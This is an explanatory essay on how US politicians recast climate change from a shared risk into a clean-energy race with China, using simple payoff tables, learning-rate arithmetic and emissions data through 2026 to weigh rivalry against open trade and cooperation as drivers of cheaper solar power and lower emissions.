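# Clean energy competition with China as a precedent for treating a shared risk as a rivalry

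## How climate change came to be described as a race with China

Climate change is caused mostly by burning coal, oil and gas, which adds carbon dioxide to the air. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally whichever country emits it. For about two decades after the first UN climate treaty, in 1992, governments mostly presented warming as a shared risk that called for joint action. From about 2010, American politicians increasingly presented it as a rivalry over who would build the solar panels, batteries and electric cars, which one country would win and another would lose. The rival they named most often was China.

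People who study climate policy disagree about how describing climate change as a race with China affected emissions. Some think rivalry led countries to build factories that they would not have built under any treaty. Others credit open trade, or think domestic interests would have produced much the same policies however climate change was described. The disagreement now interests people outside climate policy, because politicians and company heads also describe advanced artificial intelligence both as a danger to everyone and as a race between the United States and China.

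### Why waiting pays

Suppose two countries, A and B, are each deciding whether to cut emissions. A country that makes the cut bears a cost of 40, but the cut slows warming, which benefits each country by 30. The table shows the net result for each country.

| | B acts | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A acts** | A gets 20, B gets 20 | A gets −10, B gets 30 |
| **A waits** | A gets 30, B gets −10 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

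Suppose A expects B to act. If A also acts, it gains 30 from each cut and pays 40, for a net gain of 20. If A waits, it gains 30 from B's cut and pays nothing. Now suppose A expects B to wait. If A acts, it gains 30 and pays 40, for a net loss of 10. If A waits, it gets 0. So A does better by 10 if it waits, whatever B does. B faces the same numbers, so both wait and get nothing, when they could have had 20 each.

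Economists call this a collective-action problem, in which all would gain if all contributed, but each gains by leaving the cost to others. A country that benefits from others' cuts without making its own is free riding. The problem arises because half the benefit of a cut goes abroad. A cut is worth 60 to the two countries together, well above its cost, but the country that pays for it gets only 30. The other 30 is a spillover, an effect on someone who neither pays nor is paid for it.

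The game leaves out that real governments meet year after year and can reward or punish one another. There are also nearly 200 of them, which makes the problem worse because each keeps a smaller share of the benefit of its own cuts. In *Address to Joint Session of Congress*, US President Biden (2021) said that the United States produced less than 15% of the world's carbon emissions, so "if we do everything perfectly, it's not going to ultimately matter". Biden offered this as the reason for rejoining the Paris climate agreement, but a free rider could use it as a reason to do nothing.

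With these numbers, a country gains exactly 10 more by waiting than by acting. Waiting would stop being the better choice if it carried a penalty of more than 10, or if acting brought a private reward of more than 10, such as an export industry that the country keeps for itself. Climate diplomats spent most of their effort on something like the penalty, while politicians who talk of a race point to the reward.

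### Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 came closest to imposing a penalty. It set binding emission limits for industrial countries, and a country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess, plus 30%, in the next period. Developing countries, including China, had no limits. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that exempted developing countries from limits, and the United States never ratified the protocol. Canada ratified it, exceeded its limit and withdrew in 2011. The penalty applied only to members, so a country could avoid it by leaving and still benefit from other countries' emission cuts.

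Negotiators went to Copenhagen in 2009 hoping to agree on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol that would cover every large emitter. They produced only a short accord in which countries listed pledges of their own choosing, and the conference "took note" of it without adopting it. Rich countries also promised to mobilise $100 billion a year for poorer ones by 2020, in effect offering to pay them to participate. Mehling (2025), in *In the Vortex of Great Power Competition*, argues that climate change became an issue of great-power politics in this period, when China led Brazil, South Africa and India in a bloc that pressed its demands on the United States and the European Union.

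The Paris Agreement of 2015 kept the pledges and added a regular process in which each country sets its own target, reports on its progress and submits a new target every five years. Countries pay no fine for missing a target. The agreement relies on publicity and on each government's expectation that others will act if it does. This design brought in nearly every country but left the payoffs in the table almost unchanged. The United States announced its withdrawal in 2017, rejoined in 2021 and announced a second withdrawal in January 2025, and it faced no formal sanction for either withdrawal.

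Another remedy, which has had support for years, is to tax imports from countries that do little about their emissions. *Harvesting Ill Will*, a 2020 Wilson Center essay by the journalist Scott Tong, describes the European Union's planned carbon border tax as an answer to the free riding that "has long bedeviled climate talks". Such a tax penalizes countries for delaying, but it is also a trade barrier, and trade with China was already a source of conflict by 2020.

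### The Sputnik moment

The language of competition entered presidential speeches while the older approach was still in use. According to the Congressional Record (2009), Barack Obama told Congress on 24 February 2009, five weeks into the presidency, that the country that harnessed clean energy would lead the century, yet "it is China that has launched the largest effort in history" to make its economy energy efficient. Obama also complained that Germany and Japan had overtaken the United States in making solar panels and that new American hybrid cars would run on Korean batteries. A few lines later, the president mentioned the ravages of climate change and asked Congress for a "market-based cap on carbon pollution".

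A year later, Obama had begun to make the competition argument without relying on the evidence for climate change. Black Enterprise's *Transcript* of the January 2010 State of the Union shows him telling sceptics that clean energy made sense "even if you doubt the evidence", because the nation that led in it "will be the nation that leads the global economy". The American Institute in Taiwan's *Obama Bolsters Climate Commitments in State of the Union* quotes another line from the speech, "China is not waiting to revamp its economy". Obama then said the same of Germany and India.

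The House of Representatives passed a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions in June 2009, but the Senate gave up on it in July 2010, and Republicans won the House that November. On 29 November 2010, the day the annual UN climate conference opened in Cancún, Energy Secretary Steven Chu spoke at the National Press Club in Washington. The US Department of Energy summarised his speech in a press release, which described the success of China and other countries in clean energy as a new "Sputnik Moment" for the United States. The Soviet Union had launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, before the United States had launched one, and the shock led Congress to create NASA and fund a great deal of science. Chu wanted a similar mobilisation, and said that America "should not, cannot, and will not play for second place".

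The release lists seven technologies in which the United States had to innovate or fall behind. China was putting up wind turbines faster than any other nation, made 40% of the world's solar photovoltaic systems, and had more than 30 nuclear plants under construction. But the list also includes supercomputers and efficient coal plants, and the release never mentions climate change, which suggests that the worry was at least as much about technological standing as about carbon.

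Chu's speech covered more than the department's summary did. EESI (2010), the newsletter of a Washington environmental institute, reported that he compared climate sceptics to homeowners who are told repeatedly that their wiring needs replacing and keep looking for an electrician who will disagree. Harsch, covering the event for a farm-policy news service, reported that Chu expected that "a price will be placed on carbon". Chu also called China's rapid building a testing ground that created opportunities for scientific partnership, but his phrase about Sputnik was the one people repeated.

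Eight weeks later the president adopted it. In *Address Before a Joint Session of the Congress on the State of the Union*, Obama (2011) said "This is our generation's Sputnik moment", after telling Congress that China had just become home to the world's largest private solar research facility and its fastest computer. The address set a target of 80% clean electricity in America by 2035, counting nuclear power, natural gas and "clean coal", and a goal of a million electric vehicles on the road by 2015. It did not propose a carbon cap or use the words "climate change", though Obama did say that investment in clean energy would "protect our planet".

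Obama was already comparing the United States with China in February 2009, when a carbon cap still looked possible, so the climate argument's later defeat in the Senate cannot fully explain why the administration turned to rivalry. The defeat may be part of the explanation, since the timing fits and so does the line about doubting the evidence. By 2011, the administration was no longer pairing the rivalry argument with a carbon cap.

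### China's plans and Xi's pledge

The industrial plans that alarmed Chu were real. According to the Department of Energy, China had drafted a programme to spend $17 billion of central government money on cleaner vehicles and to produce 5 million "new energy vehicles" (the Chinese term for battery-electric, plug-in hybrid and fuel-cell cars) by 2020. The State Council, China's cabinet, confirmed the 5 million target in 2012, and by the end of 2020 about 4.9 million such vehicles were on Chinese roads.

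In 2015 China introduced Made in China 2025, a plan for ten advanced industries. According to Tong, writing for the Wilson Center, its pillar sectors included new energy vehicles, power equipment and high-speed rail, and the goal was for 70% of their core content to come from China. For several years the government also, in practice, limited electric-car subsidies to cars with batteries from an approved list of makers, which excluded the big South Korean firms. Support meant to build a domestic clean-energy industry as well as cut emissions is called green industrial policy. In these plans, building the industry took priority over cutting emissions, and the government also wanted to reduce oil imports and city air pollution.

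Chinese leaders speaking abroad described climate change as a shared risk. On 22 September 2020, at a low point in relations with Washington, President Xi Jinping promised the UN General Assembly that China would aim to have its carbon dioxide emissions "peak before 2030 and achieve carbon neutrality before 2060", meaning it would by then remove as much carbon dioxide as it emitted (*Statement by Xi Jinping at the General Debate of the 75th Session*). According to the World Resources Institute's *STATEMENT* (2020), issued the same day, the announcement was a surprise, and China's leadership had never before committed to net zero.

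Xi rejected a "zero-sum approach". In the paragraph containing the carbon pledge, Xi called the Earth "our shared homeland" and urged countries to seize the opportunities of a new round of "industrial transformation". Further on, Xi accepted that countries may compete so long as the competition is "positive and healthy in nature". China was by then the largest maker of most of the equipment that a carbon-neutral world would need, so it could expect cooperation to bring it orders.

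### The Biden years

Washington's general rivalry with China had hardened before climate policy became part of it. The first Trump administration declared the return of great-power competition in its 2017 security strategy and had no interest in a climate race. By the summer of 2020, policy analysts were trying to connect the two. Tong's essay for the Wilson Center quotes Sarah Ladislaw, an energy scholar at a Washington think tank, who proposed "a space race in the climate space" and asked whether it could persuade politicians hostile to China to support a climate strategy. Tong cautioned that a climate race would mean little without spending comparable to the space program's. NASA took about 4% of the federal budget in 1966, and a consultancy's estimate for a carbon-free American grid, $4.5 trillion over 20 years, came to about the same share.

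The Biden administration took up the idea within weeks of taking office, though it rarely described climate change as a rivalry with China without also describing it as a shared risk. Its interim security guidance of March 2021 said that strategic competition "does not, and should not, preclude working with China" and listed climate change among the areas for joint work (Tandon, 2021). In an April speech beside Chesapeake Bay, Secretary of State Antony Blinken said it was hard to imagine winning the long-term competition with China "if we cannot lead the renewable energy revolution" (The Hill, *Blinken says US falling behind China as global leader on climate change*). PBS NewsHour's *Blinken says U.S. falling behind China on renewable industry exports* (2021) reports his warning that America could "miss the chance to shape the world's climate future".

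Nine days after Blinken's speech, Biden told Congress that there was no reason why wind-turbine blades "can't be built in Pittsburgh instead of Beijing". Later in the same address he called the climate crisis "a global fight". He described the competition with China most sharply on 18 May 2021, at a Ford plant about to launch an electric pickup truck. "Right now China is leading in this race," Biden (2021) said in *Remarks at the Ford Rouge Electric Vehicle Center in Dearborn, Michigan*, before adding, "They will not win this race." He put China's share of battery manufacturing capacity at 80% and attributed its lead to scale, not to better technology. He also told the audience of car workers that the words "climate crisis" made him think of jobs.

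The White House's *National Security Strategy* (2022), published that October, ranked climate change as the greatest of the shared problems and "potentially existential for all nations". It also described China as the only competitor with both the intent to reshape the international order and, increasingly, the power to do it. It combined the two by proposing to use the impulses of competition to "create a race to the top" on shared problems, while cooperating with any country, including rivals, that would work constructively. It conceded that rivalry made cooperation harder. Two months earlier, Congress had passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest American climate law, which its supporters defended both as a response to climate change and as a way to compete with China.

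In August 2022, amid tension over Taiwan, China suspended its climate talks with the United States. Mehling takes this as evidence that conflicts unrelated to climate can disrupt climate cooperation.

### Joint statements during the rivalry

The rivalry frame never fully replaced the view of climate change as a shared risk. In November 2014, almost four years after the Sputnik speeches, Obama and Xi jointly announced their countries' emission targets in Beijing. The United States would cut its emissions to 26 to 28% below their 2005 level by 2025, and China's emissions would peak around 2030. Mehling regards this coordination as pivotal to the adoption of the Paris Agreement a year later. In the two-country game, each government could see the other's move, which weakened the fear of acting alone. Also in 2014, the US Commerce Department was widening its duties on Chinese solar panels.

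In late 2023, diplomats again treated clean energy as a shared project while trade officials treated it as a rivalry. After talks in November at Sunnylands, an estate in California, the US and Chinese governments issued a joint statement backing the goal of tripling the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030 and agreeing to start a climate working group. About two weeks later, the US Treasury proposed rules to deny tax credits to electric cars whose batteries came from firms with specified ties to China. Because no long period after 2010 had only one of these ways of describing the problem in use, it is hard to attribute any later change in emissions to either.

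### Learning rates and China's share of production

Solar panels and batteries became much cheaper over the same period, and the size of the fall matters to later arguments about who deserves the credit. Engineers measure this fall by the learning rate, the percentage by which a technology's cost drops each time its cumulative production doubles. At a learning rate of 20%, a panel that costs $1.00 costs $0.80 after one doubling, $0.64 after two and about $0.11 after ten. The cost after *n* doublings is the starting cost multiplied by (1 − *r*)ⁿ, where *r* is the learning rate. Solar panels have had a learning rate of roughly 20% or slightly higher for about four decades.

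The formula depends on cumulative production, not time. Each doubling requires factories to make as many panels as the world has ever made before, whether that takes one year or ten, so doublings come quickly at first but later require enormous production. The rate is also only a pattern in past data. It combines the effects of better designs, bigger factories and cheaper materials, and analysts usually measure it from prices, which can drop below cost when factories make more panels than buyers want. Suntech, once a leading Chinese panel maker, went bankrupt in 2013, largely because Chinese overproduction had pushed prices down.

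Most of the recent doublings happened in China. The Department of Energy put China's share of solar manufacturing at 40% in 2010. In 2020 the Wilson Center repeated an estimate that put China's share at 60% for solar panels and 50% for electric vehicles. The International Energy Agency's *Global EV Outlook 2025* reports that 17.3 million electric cars were built worldwide in 2024, 12.4 million of them in China, or just over 70%. By the agency's figures, China also makes more than three-quarters of the world's electric car batteries, and its share of solar manufacturing exceeds 80% at every main stage, from purified silicon to the finished panel. The earlier and later numbers come from different sources and do not measure quite the same thing, but China's share has undoubtedly risen. By the time Biden spoke at the Ford plant, China clearly led the contest that Chu had described in 2010, and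 its lead has grown since.

Cheaper equipment also changes the two-country game. Suppose the initial cost of acting, 40, is all for equipment with a learning rate of 20%. After one doubling, the cost falls to 32, still more than the 30 that a country gains from its own cut. After two doublings, it falls to 25.6, so a country that acts alone comes out 4.4 ahead. Acting is then better than waiting whatever the other country does, which removes the collective-action problem without a treaty or a penalty.

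In practice, much of the cost of cutting emissions lies in grids, buildings, steel and farming, where costs have not fallen like that. Someone also had to pay for the first two doublings when, by the logic of the game, no country had a reason to do so on climate grounds alone. Germany, Spain, Italy and Japan bought expensive early panels, and Chinese local governments and banks funded the factories that made them.

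## The view that rivalry speeds up emissions cuts

Some analysts think rivalry can motivate governments to cut emissions when concern about the climate alone does not. A government that will not spend money to slow warming may spend it to beat China or to keep up with the United States.

Proponents of this view disagree about how rivalry would cut emissions. Andrew Erickson, who teaches strategy at the US Naval War College, and Gabriel Collins, an energy researcher at Rice University's Baker Institute, want to coerce China by taxing its exports until it burns less coal. The political scientists Jeff Colgan and Nicholas Miller expect the United States and China to outbid each other for other countries' loyalty. The political scientist Scott Moore thinks leaders compete with their climate pledges and governments spend more on clean technology when they have a rival to beat. Evidence for one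 of these mechanisms may not support the others. For example, China could ignore every threat and still build many solar panels because it wanted to dominate the industry.

### Taxing China's exports

Erickson and Collins (2021) begin their argument in *Competition with China Can Save the Planet* with China's coal use. China burned more than 4 billion tonnes a year, half the world's total, and got about 65% of its electricity from coal. In 2020 its coal-fired capacity grew by about 30 gigawatts (GW), roughly the output of 30 large nuclear reactors, while capacity elsewhere shrank by 17 GW. Chinese companies were building or planning nearly 200 GW more, and coal plants often run for 40 years or longer. Erickson and Collins concluded that, despite Xi's promises at the UN, "serious decarbonization remains a distant prospect".

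Erickson and Collins also thought that China was using climate talks to win concessions on other matters. In January 2021 Blinken said that Washington would work with China on climate while pressing it on human rights. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman replied that climate cooperation "is closely linked with bilateral relations as a whole". The European Union's climate chief then reportedly avoided both human rights and the planned carbon border tax in a call with a Chinese vice premier. Erickson and Collins argued that a country that asks China for cooperation must make concessions first and may get nothing in return. China suspended climate talks over Taiwan in 2022, which fits their account of how Beijing links the issues.

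Collins and Erickson proposed that the United States gather a coalition, mostly of rich industrial countries, to tax goods according to the carbon emitted in making them. Chinese goods made with coal power would become more expensive, and American manufacturers would face less competition from them. Their longer follow-up report, *China's Climate Cooperation Smokescreen*, explains that they expected Beijing to give way because the tax would threaten China's growth model, on which the Communist Party's legitimacy depends. They wanted negotiations eventually, and thought China would bargain seriously only with a united coalition.

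Geall, Peters and colleagues (2021) argued for cooperation instead in *Can America Trust China to Fight Climate Change?* Erickson and Collins replied that the threat of carbon taxation was "the only Archimedean lever powerful enough to incentivize a timely transformation". They also hoped competition would appeal to both American parties, so that the policy would survive a change of president.

In the two-country game, the carbon tariff is a penalty for waiting. Suppose A acts and charges B 15 if B waits. B then gets 15 by waiting and 20 by acting, so it acts. Canada could escape the Kyoto Protocol's penalty by leaving the treaty, but an exporter can escape a tariff only by selling somewhere else. But a foreign tariff does not directly affect most of China's emissions, which come from making electricity and goods for use in China. The United States would also have to tax its own carbon to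 keep its tariff from looking like ordinary protectionism, and Congress has never agreed to such a tax.

### Competing for followers

*The rewards of rivalry* (Colgan and Miller, 2022) describes the United States and China as leaders of two rival hierarchies, each trying to attract and keep other countries. One method is competitive shaming, in which a power draws attention to its rival's abuses. Another is outbidding, in which it offers countries larger economic benefits than its rival does. Those countries gain from both. Colgan and Miller add that rivals sometimes build joint institutions against a common threat.

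Their model comes from the Cold War. Their 2019 paper, *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing*, finds that Soviet shaming led the United States to start Atoms for Peace, a 1950s programme that offered civilian nuclear technology to other countries. The two powers soon worked together to create the International Atomic Energy Agency, which placed safeguards on such help. The history supports their claim that rivals can compete and cooperate at once. But it also suggests a danger in outbidding, since the superpowers were handing out technology that could bring a country closer to a bomb and needed an agency to contain the risk.

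Colgan and Miller thought the Inflation Reduction Act had put the United States in a position to shame China. They thought the United States and its European partners could make China choose between cleaning up and becoming "a climate villain in the court of world opinion". They also warned that leaders can become obsessed with a rival's influence, as American leaders did in Vietnam, and that domestic electoral politics could undermine the strategy.

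*China's New Climate Pledge* (Moore 2021) offers more specific evidence. In September 2021 Xi promised that China, the largest public financier of overseas coal plants, would stop building them. Most other major economies had agreed that May to end such financing, which the European Union had said "must stop now". Moore expected Xi's promise to blunt this criticism before the UN climate conference in Glasgow, and noted that Chinese state-owned commercial banks regarded the promise as binding on their own lending. The United States had set up a development lender and authorised it to lend up to $60 billion, largely to counter China's influence in poorer countries. The lender pledged a third of its investments to climate projects.

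Moore says only that countries made these commitments despite competition and "arguably even because of it". Europe criticized China's coal lending, as did the United States, China's main rival. Moore also credits years of diplomacy for Obama and Xi's joint announcement in 2014, so his account includes a large success for cooperation.

Pledges are also easy to weaken later. At a climate summit Biden hosted in April 2021, Xi said China would gradually reduce its coal consumption between 2026 and 2030. *China's CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026 due to plummeting oil use* (Myllyvirta, 2026) reports that the government's new five-year plans call only for coal consumption to "enter a plateau" in that period. Xi got credit for the pledge in 2021, five years before anyone could check whether China would keep it.

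Another problem is that outbidding only works if both countries take part. In 2025 the United States announced its second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and suspended foreign aid (The Diplomat, 2025), so China had less to outbid. A contributor to ChinaFile's *How Should the U.S. Approach Climate Diplomacy with China?* had already observed during the first Trump administration that China could look like a climate leader just by staying in the agreement.

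### The game with an industrial prize

A country can out-produce a rival without a threat or an audience. Each country builds clean industries because it wants the factories, exports and jobs for itself, and emissions fall as a by-product.

Suppose the two countries in the earlier game are also competing for an industry worth 30. A country that acts alone wins the whole industry. If both act, or neither does, each gets 15. The costs and climate benefits are as before.

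| | B acts | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A acts** | A gets 35, B gets 35 | A gets 20, B gets 30 |
| **A waits** | A gets 30, B gets 20 | A gets 15, B gets 15 |

If B acts, A gets 35 by acting and 30 by waiting. If B waits, A gets 20 by acting and 15 by waiting. Acting is better by 5 in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both act without needing a treaty or penalty.

A country does better by acting only if the prize, *P*, is worth more than 20. Without the prize, acting leaves it 10 worse off than waiting. Acting also wins it an extra half of the prize, since it gets half instead of nothing if the other country acts, and all instead of half if the other waits. This gain, *P*/2, must be more than 10 to outweigh the loss.

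The prize is worth 30 in total whatever the countries do, so competing for it does not change their joint gain from acting, which is 40, as in the original game. The prize encourages emissions cuts because each country wants to take the industry from the other, and cutting emissions is the way to do it.

So the incentive also depends on the contest still being open. Suppose A thinks that China, as country B, is so far ahead that acting would raise A's own share by only a tenth. The prize would then have to be worth more than 100 to make acting worthwhile. If A thinks it has lost the industry altogether, it is back in the original game and waits. If B is certain of keeping the industry whatever it does, the prize gives B no reason to act either. Politicians who use the rivalry frame therefore have to persuade voters that their country is behind but can still win, as Biden did at the Ford plant.

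The game also assumes that a country wins the industry by cutting its own emissions, but a country can make solar panels in factories that run on coal power and sell them abroad.

### Why a subsidy race might help

Governments usually try to avoid subsidy races, because each government spends more to attract an industry that would have existed anyway. One reason economists think clean technology is different is that buyers of solar panels have little reason to consider the climate benefit to other people, so they buy fewer panels than would be best for everyone.

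The other reason is that firms learn from one another. Suppose a panel costs $1.00 to make and buyers will pay $0.90. With a learning rate of 20%, a firm that sold at a loss until cumulative production had doubled would cut the cost to $0.80. If no other firm could use what it had learned, it could earn $0.10 on every panel and might recover its losses. But engineers change jobs, and equipment makers sell the same improved machines to everyone. Rivals soon make panels for $0.80 too, competition pushes the price towards that level, and the first firm never gets its money back. So firms hold back from making the early panels, even though buyers would benefit from the lower cost for decades.

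A subsidy can pay the pioneer for the benefits that go to others. But governments, like firms, are tempted to let others go first, since a country that pays for early solar panels makes later ones cheaper for everyone. Rivalry might overcome this temptation. Too little is spent on clean technology without government support, so two governments that each spend more to win may bring the total closer to the right amount. They may also spend too much, since a government that is trying to win has no reason to stop at that amount.

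Another contributor to ChinaFile cited a bill that the US Senate had passed in June 2021, with about $250 billion for technology and research, as a sign that competition with China could increase public spending. Much of the money was for semiconductors and general science, though, so the bill was better evidence that rivalry could raise spending than that the money would go to clean energy. In *Productive Competition*, an essay for the Washington think tank CSIS, Sarah Ladislaw proposed a climate waiver at the World Trade Organization so that countries could subsidise and protect clean industries without breaking trade rules.

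The learning argument is in some tension with the idea of an industrial prize. A country that pays for early production cannot keep the industry for long if knowledge spreads freely, and private firms have less need of a subsidy if it hardly spreads at all. The case for a race is strongest when knowledge spreads faster among firms within a country than across borders. This may be true of solar panels, whose makers cluster near their suppliers, but Chinese firms also learned a great deal from foreign equipment and foreign-trained engineers.

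### China's emissions since 2021

Erickson and Collins argued in 2021 that "only true leverage" could make Beijing take on the "heavy lift" of replacing 10% of China's coal power with renewables, a claim that later events can test. In a part of their reply that the Rawabet Center reprinted, they estimated that this could require nearly as much new wind capacity as China had ever built, or more than one and a half times its existing solar capacity.

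At the end of 2020 China had about 280 GW of wind power and 250 GW of solar, so the estimate came to nearly 280 GW of new wind or about 380 GW of new solar. By the end of September 2026 China had 700 GW of wind and 1,310 GW of solar, according to Xinhua's *China's wind and solar power capacity tops 2 billion kW* (2026). It had added about 420 GW of wind and 1,060 GW of solar, roughly four times the amount Erickson and Collins thought it would build only under pressure. The United States never imposed the carbon tariff they proposed.

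Emissions changed more slowly than capacity. Emissions rose by about 1.7% a year in the five years to 2020, according to the Center for American Progress. The later figures in the table come mostly from Lauri Myllyvirta, an analyst at the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, who estimates them from official and commercial data.

| Period | Change in China's CO2 emissions from a year earlier | Main influences |
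|---|---|---|
| First half of 2021 | about +9% | Stimulus spending after Covid |
| Third quarter of 2021 | about −0.5% | End of the post-lockdown surge |
| 2024 | +0.8% | Rebound early in the year, then a plateau |
| 2025 | −0.3% | Clean power growth, less cement, more chemicals |
| First quarter of 2026 | +2% | More wasted wind and solar power |
| Second quarter of 2026 | −1% | Sharp fall in oil use |
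| Third quarter of 2026 | −3.1% | Less coal power and less oil |

The 2021 figures are from Myllyvirta (2021), *China's CO2 emissions see first quarterly fall since post-lockdown surge*, and the 2024 figure is from Reuters' *China's CO2 Emissions Haven't Risen For 18 Months, Analysis Finds*. Emissions have been roughly flat since March 2024, which Myllyvirta (2026), in *China's CO2 emissions have now been 'flat or falling' for 21 months*, attributes mainly to clean power. Electricity demand grew by 520 terawatt-hours in 2025, while output from solar, wind and nuclear plants grew by about 530. Almost all of the new clean power therefore met new demand, and coal-fired generation fell by only 1.9%.

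Some of the recent decline has little to do with clean energy. In 2025 fossil fuel emissions rose by 0.1%, and total emissions fell only because cement emissions dropped by 7%. In 2026 a crisis in the Strait of Hormuz disrupted oil supplies from the Gulf. Electric vehicles accounted for about a third of the fall in China's oil use in the first half of the year, and Myllyvirta attributes part of the rest to people and businesses adapting to the shock. The third-quarter figures are better evidence of a lasting change. *China's quarterly CO2 falls 3% in largest drop since Covid* (Myllyvirta, 2026) finds that clean power grew by more than twice as much as electricity demand. Electric vehicles, including plug-in hybrids, made up a record 67% of passenger car sales in September. Over the first nine months of 2026, emissions fell by about 0.5%.

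Erickson and Collins were right that China would keep building coal plants. It added 30 GW in the first half of 2026, the most since 2016, and retired less than 3 GW. Another 204 GW was under construction. China also missed its target of cutting carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of economic output, by 18% between 2020 and 2025. It cut it by 12%. The economy grew by about 30% over those years, so emissions from fossil fuels were roughly 14% higher in 2025 than in 2020.

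Their forecast that China would burn another 100 billion tonnes of coal by some point between 2045 and 2060 could also still come true. If coal use plateaus at 4 billion tonnes a year, China will burn that much in 25 years, so the forecast will be wrong only if coal use falls substantially. However, the new plants are a poor guide to how much coal China will burn, because the average coal plant is running for fewer and fewer hours.

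The evidence gives less support to Erickson and Collins's claim that only outside pressure could move Beijing. The closest match to their proposal is the European Union's carbon border charge, which covers imports of a few products such as steel, aluminium and cement. CSIS's *The New Carbon Order* calls it a "particularly influential factor" in China's approach to carbon governance. Clausing, Elkerbout and colleagues, in *How Carbon Border Adjustments Might Drive Global Climate Policy Momentum*, find that countries around the world have increased their use of carbon pricing, which the charge gives them an incentive to do. So border charges probably affect policy. But the plateau in China's emissions came mostly from solar panels, wind turbines and electric vehicles, which the European charge did little to promote. China has also joined the European Union in a coalition on carbon pricing formed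 at the 2025 UN climate conference, according to the Niskanen Center, an American think tank. The United States, which Erickson and Collins wanted to lead such a coalition against China, is not a member.

China's record fits the idea of an industrial prize better, though it does not show that China needed a rival. A third contributor to ChinaFile argued in 2021 that the best way to speed up China's transition was for the United States and Europe to pull ahead in clean technology, because Beijing wanted to lead the field. But China installed record amounts of wind and solar power in 2025, when it was already far ahead and the United States was withdrawing from the Paris Agreement, so fear of being overtaken is an unlikely explanation. Clean energy was by then a major source of China's economic growth, so officials had a reason to keep building whatever the United States did.

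## The view that open trade and cooperation did the work

Solar panels were already cheap when China began installing them in record numbers, and many analysts think rivalry did little to lower their price. They argue that prices fell because researchers, machines, money and finished panels moved freely between countries. They see the contest with China as a threat to the process that made clean energy affordable.

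Some people who hold this view mainly defend trade, while others mainly defend diplomacy. Governments do not always pursue the two together. In 2014, the United States announced emission targets jointly with China but also widened its duties on solar imports.

### How solar power became cheap

Gregory Nemet, a professor of public affairs at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, interviewed 75 people in 18 countries to reconstruct the history of solar power. In *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (2019), he writes that the cost of panels has fallen by more than a factor of 10,000 since companies first sold them in 1957. He credits the United States, Japan, Germany, Australia and China, in that order.

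Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, made the first practical solar cell in 1954 while looking for a way to power remote telephone equipment. After Arab countries cut off oil supplies in 1973, the US government spent about $2 billion on solar research over ten years, which drew in engineers from the space and electronics industries. The Reagan administration then cut the solar budget by 90%, and many of the researchers scattered.

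Japan had lost its Arab oil too, and it kept up a smaller but steadier research programme. Its electronics companies put tiny solar cells into calculators, watches and toys. Nemet explains in *Greg Nemet on Technological Change and How Solar Became Cheap*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, that these products could only use cells that cost almost nothing, so the companies had to learn to make them cheaply. In 1994 the Japanese government began paying half the cost of rooftop panels, then reduced its share to zero over ten years. About 200,000 households took part. The cost of an installation fell by more than 65% in the following decade, according to MacroPolo (2021), a think tank's publication on China.

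Germany created a much larger market. The Green Party had entered government in 1998, and in 2000 parliament passed a feed-in tariff, which guaranteed owners of solar panels an above-market price for their electricity for 20 years. People who installed panels later got a lower rate. Germany took that idea from Japan and the long fixed-price contract from California, which had used it to attract investors to wind farms in the 1980s. The German solar market quadrupled in the first year, and German engineering firms developed machines that automated panel production.

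Most of the Chinese entrepreneurs who supplied this market had trained in Australia. Researchers at the University of New South Wales tried to start production in China in the mid-1990s but gave up. Around 2001, a former student who had translated for them during that attempt raised $5 million and opened a small factory in Wuxi, near Shanghai. This was Suntech, the company that went bankrupt in 2013. German buyers at a trade fair doubted that a Chinese firm could make good panels until they heard that its founders had worked on the world's most efficient cells in Sydney.

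Suntech's first production line could make 10 megawatts of panels a year. Six months later the company added a 30-megawatt line, and with each new line its engineers cut out a step or automated one. After Germany raised its solar subsidy in 2004, Chinese manufacturers needed far bigger factories. China's central government did not yet take solar power seriously, so the manufacturers raised hundreds of millions of dollars by selling shares on the New York Stock Exchange. They bought equipment from Switzerland, Italy and the United States, and many Germans came to Wuxi, Suntech's home city, to set up production lines.

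Beijing became a major backer of the solar industry only after the 2008 financial crisis, when other governments were cutting their subsidies. It declared solar power a strategic industry, made $30 billion to $40 billion available to keep manufacturers in business, and introduced its own feed-in tariff. From 2013, China was the world's largest market for solar panels as well as the largest producer.

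In his history, Nemet makes a good case that no single country could have done this as quickly alone, since at nearly every step someone used knowledge, equipment or money from abroad. He also compares solar power with nuclear power, where governments restrict who may do research because of the link to weapons, and he thinks these restrictions slowed progress. That comparison is weaker, because a nuclear plant costs billions of dollars and engineers get few chances to improve the design, whereas Suntech could try something new every few months.

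Solar power may also be an unusually international case. Joanna Lewis, who studies Chinese energy policy at Georgetown University, told the Hoover Institution (2025) that China built its wind industry on foreign technology but had already overtaken Western firms in lithium-ion batteries, so it had little battery technology to import. Chinese battery makers also grew under subsidy rules that kept out their South Korean rivals.

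### Governments that wanted the industry

The most serious objection to this account is that many of the governments involved were seeking a national advantage. The American research programme was meant to free the country from foreign oil. *Varieties of Innovation in Wind and Solar Industries*, a chapter by the political scientist Jonas Nahm, finds that the Chinese, German and US governments all had to justify spending on renewable energy to their publics, and did so by promising growth and jobs. Chinese firms could sell their panels abroad because trade was open, but some of the money for their factories was provided out of ambition to own an industry. Because open trade and national ambition were both present throughout, we cannot tell from this history how far either would have brought prices down without the other.

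Defenders of open trade reply that governments did not get the industries they wanted, and that this was fortunate. Each government hoped for a complete national industry, from invention to finished product, but companies specialised. More than 70 German firms made equipment for solar factories, while fewer than a dozen made panels or wind turbines. Most American solar firms in 2009 were start-ups working on new kinds of cell, and Chinese firms concentrated on mass production. According to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, in his book manuscript Nahm disputes the idea that globalisation is mainly about competition and stresses how much firms depended on partners abroad. On this reading, governments supplied the money for national reasons, and open trade allowed that money to produce cheap panels for everyone.

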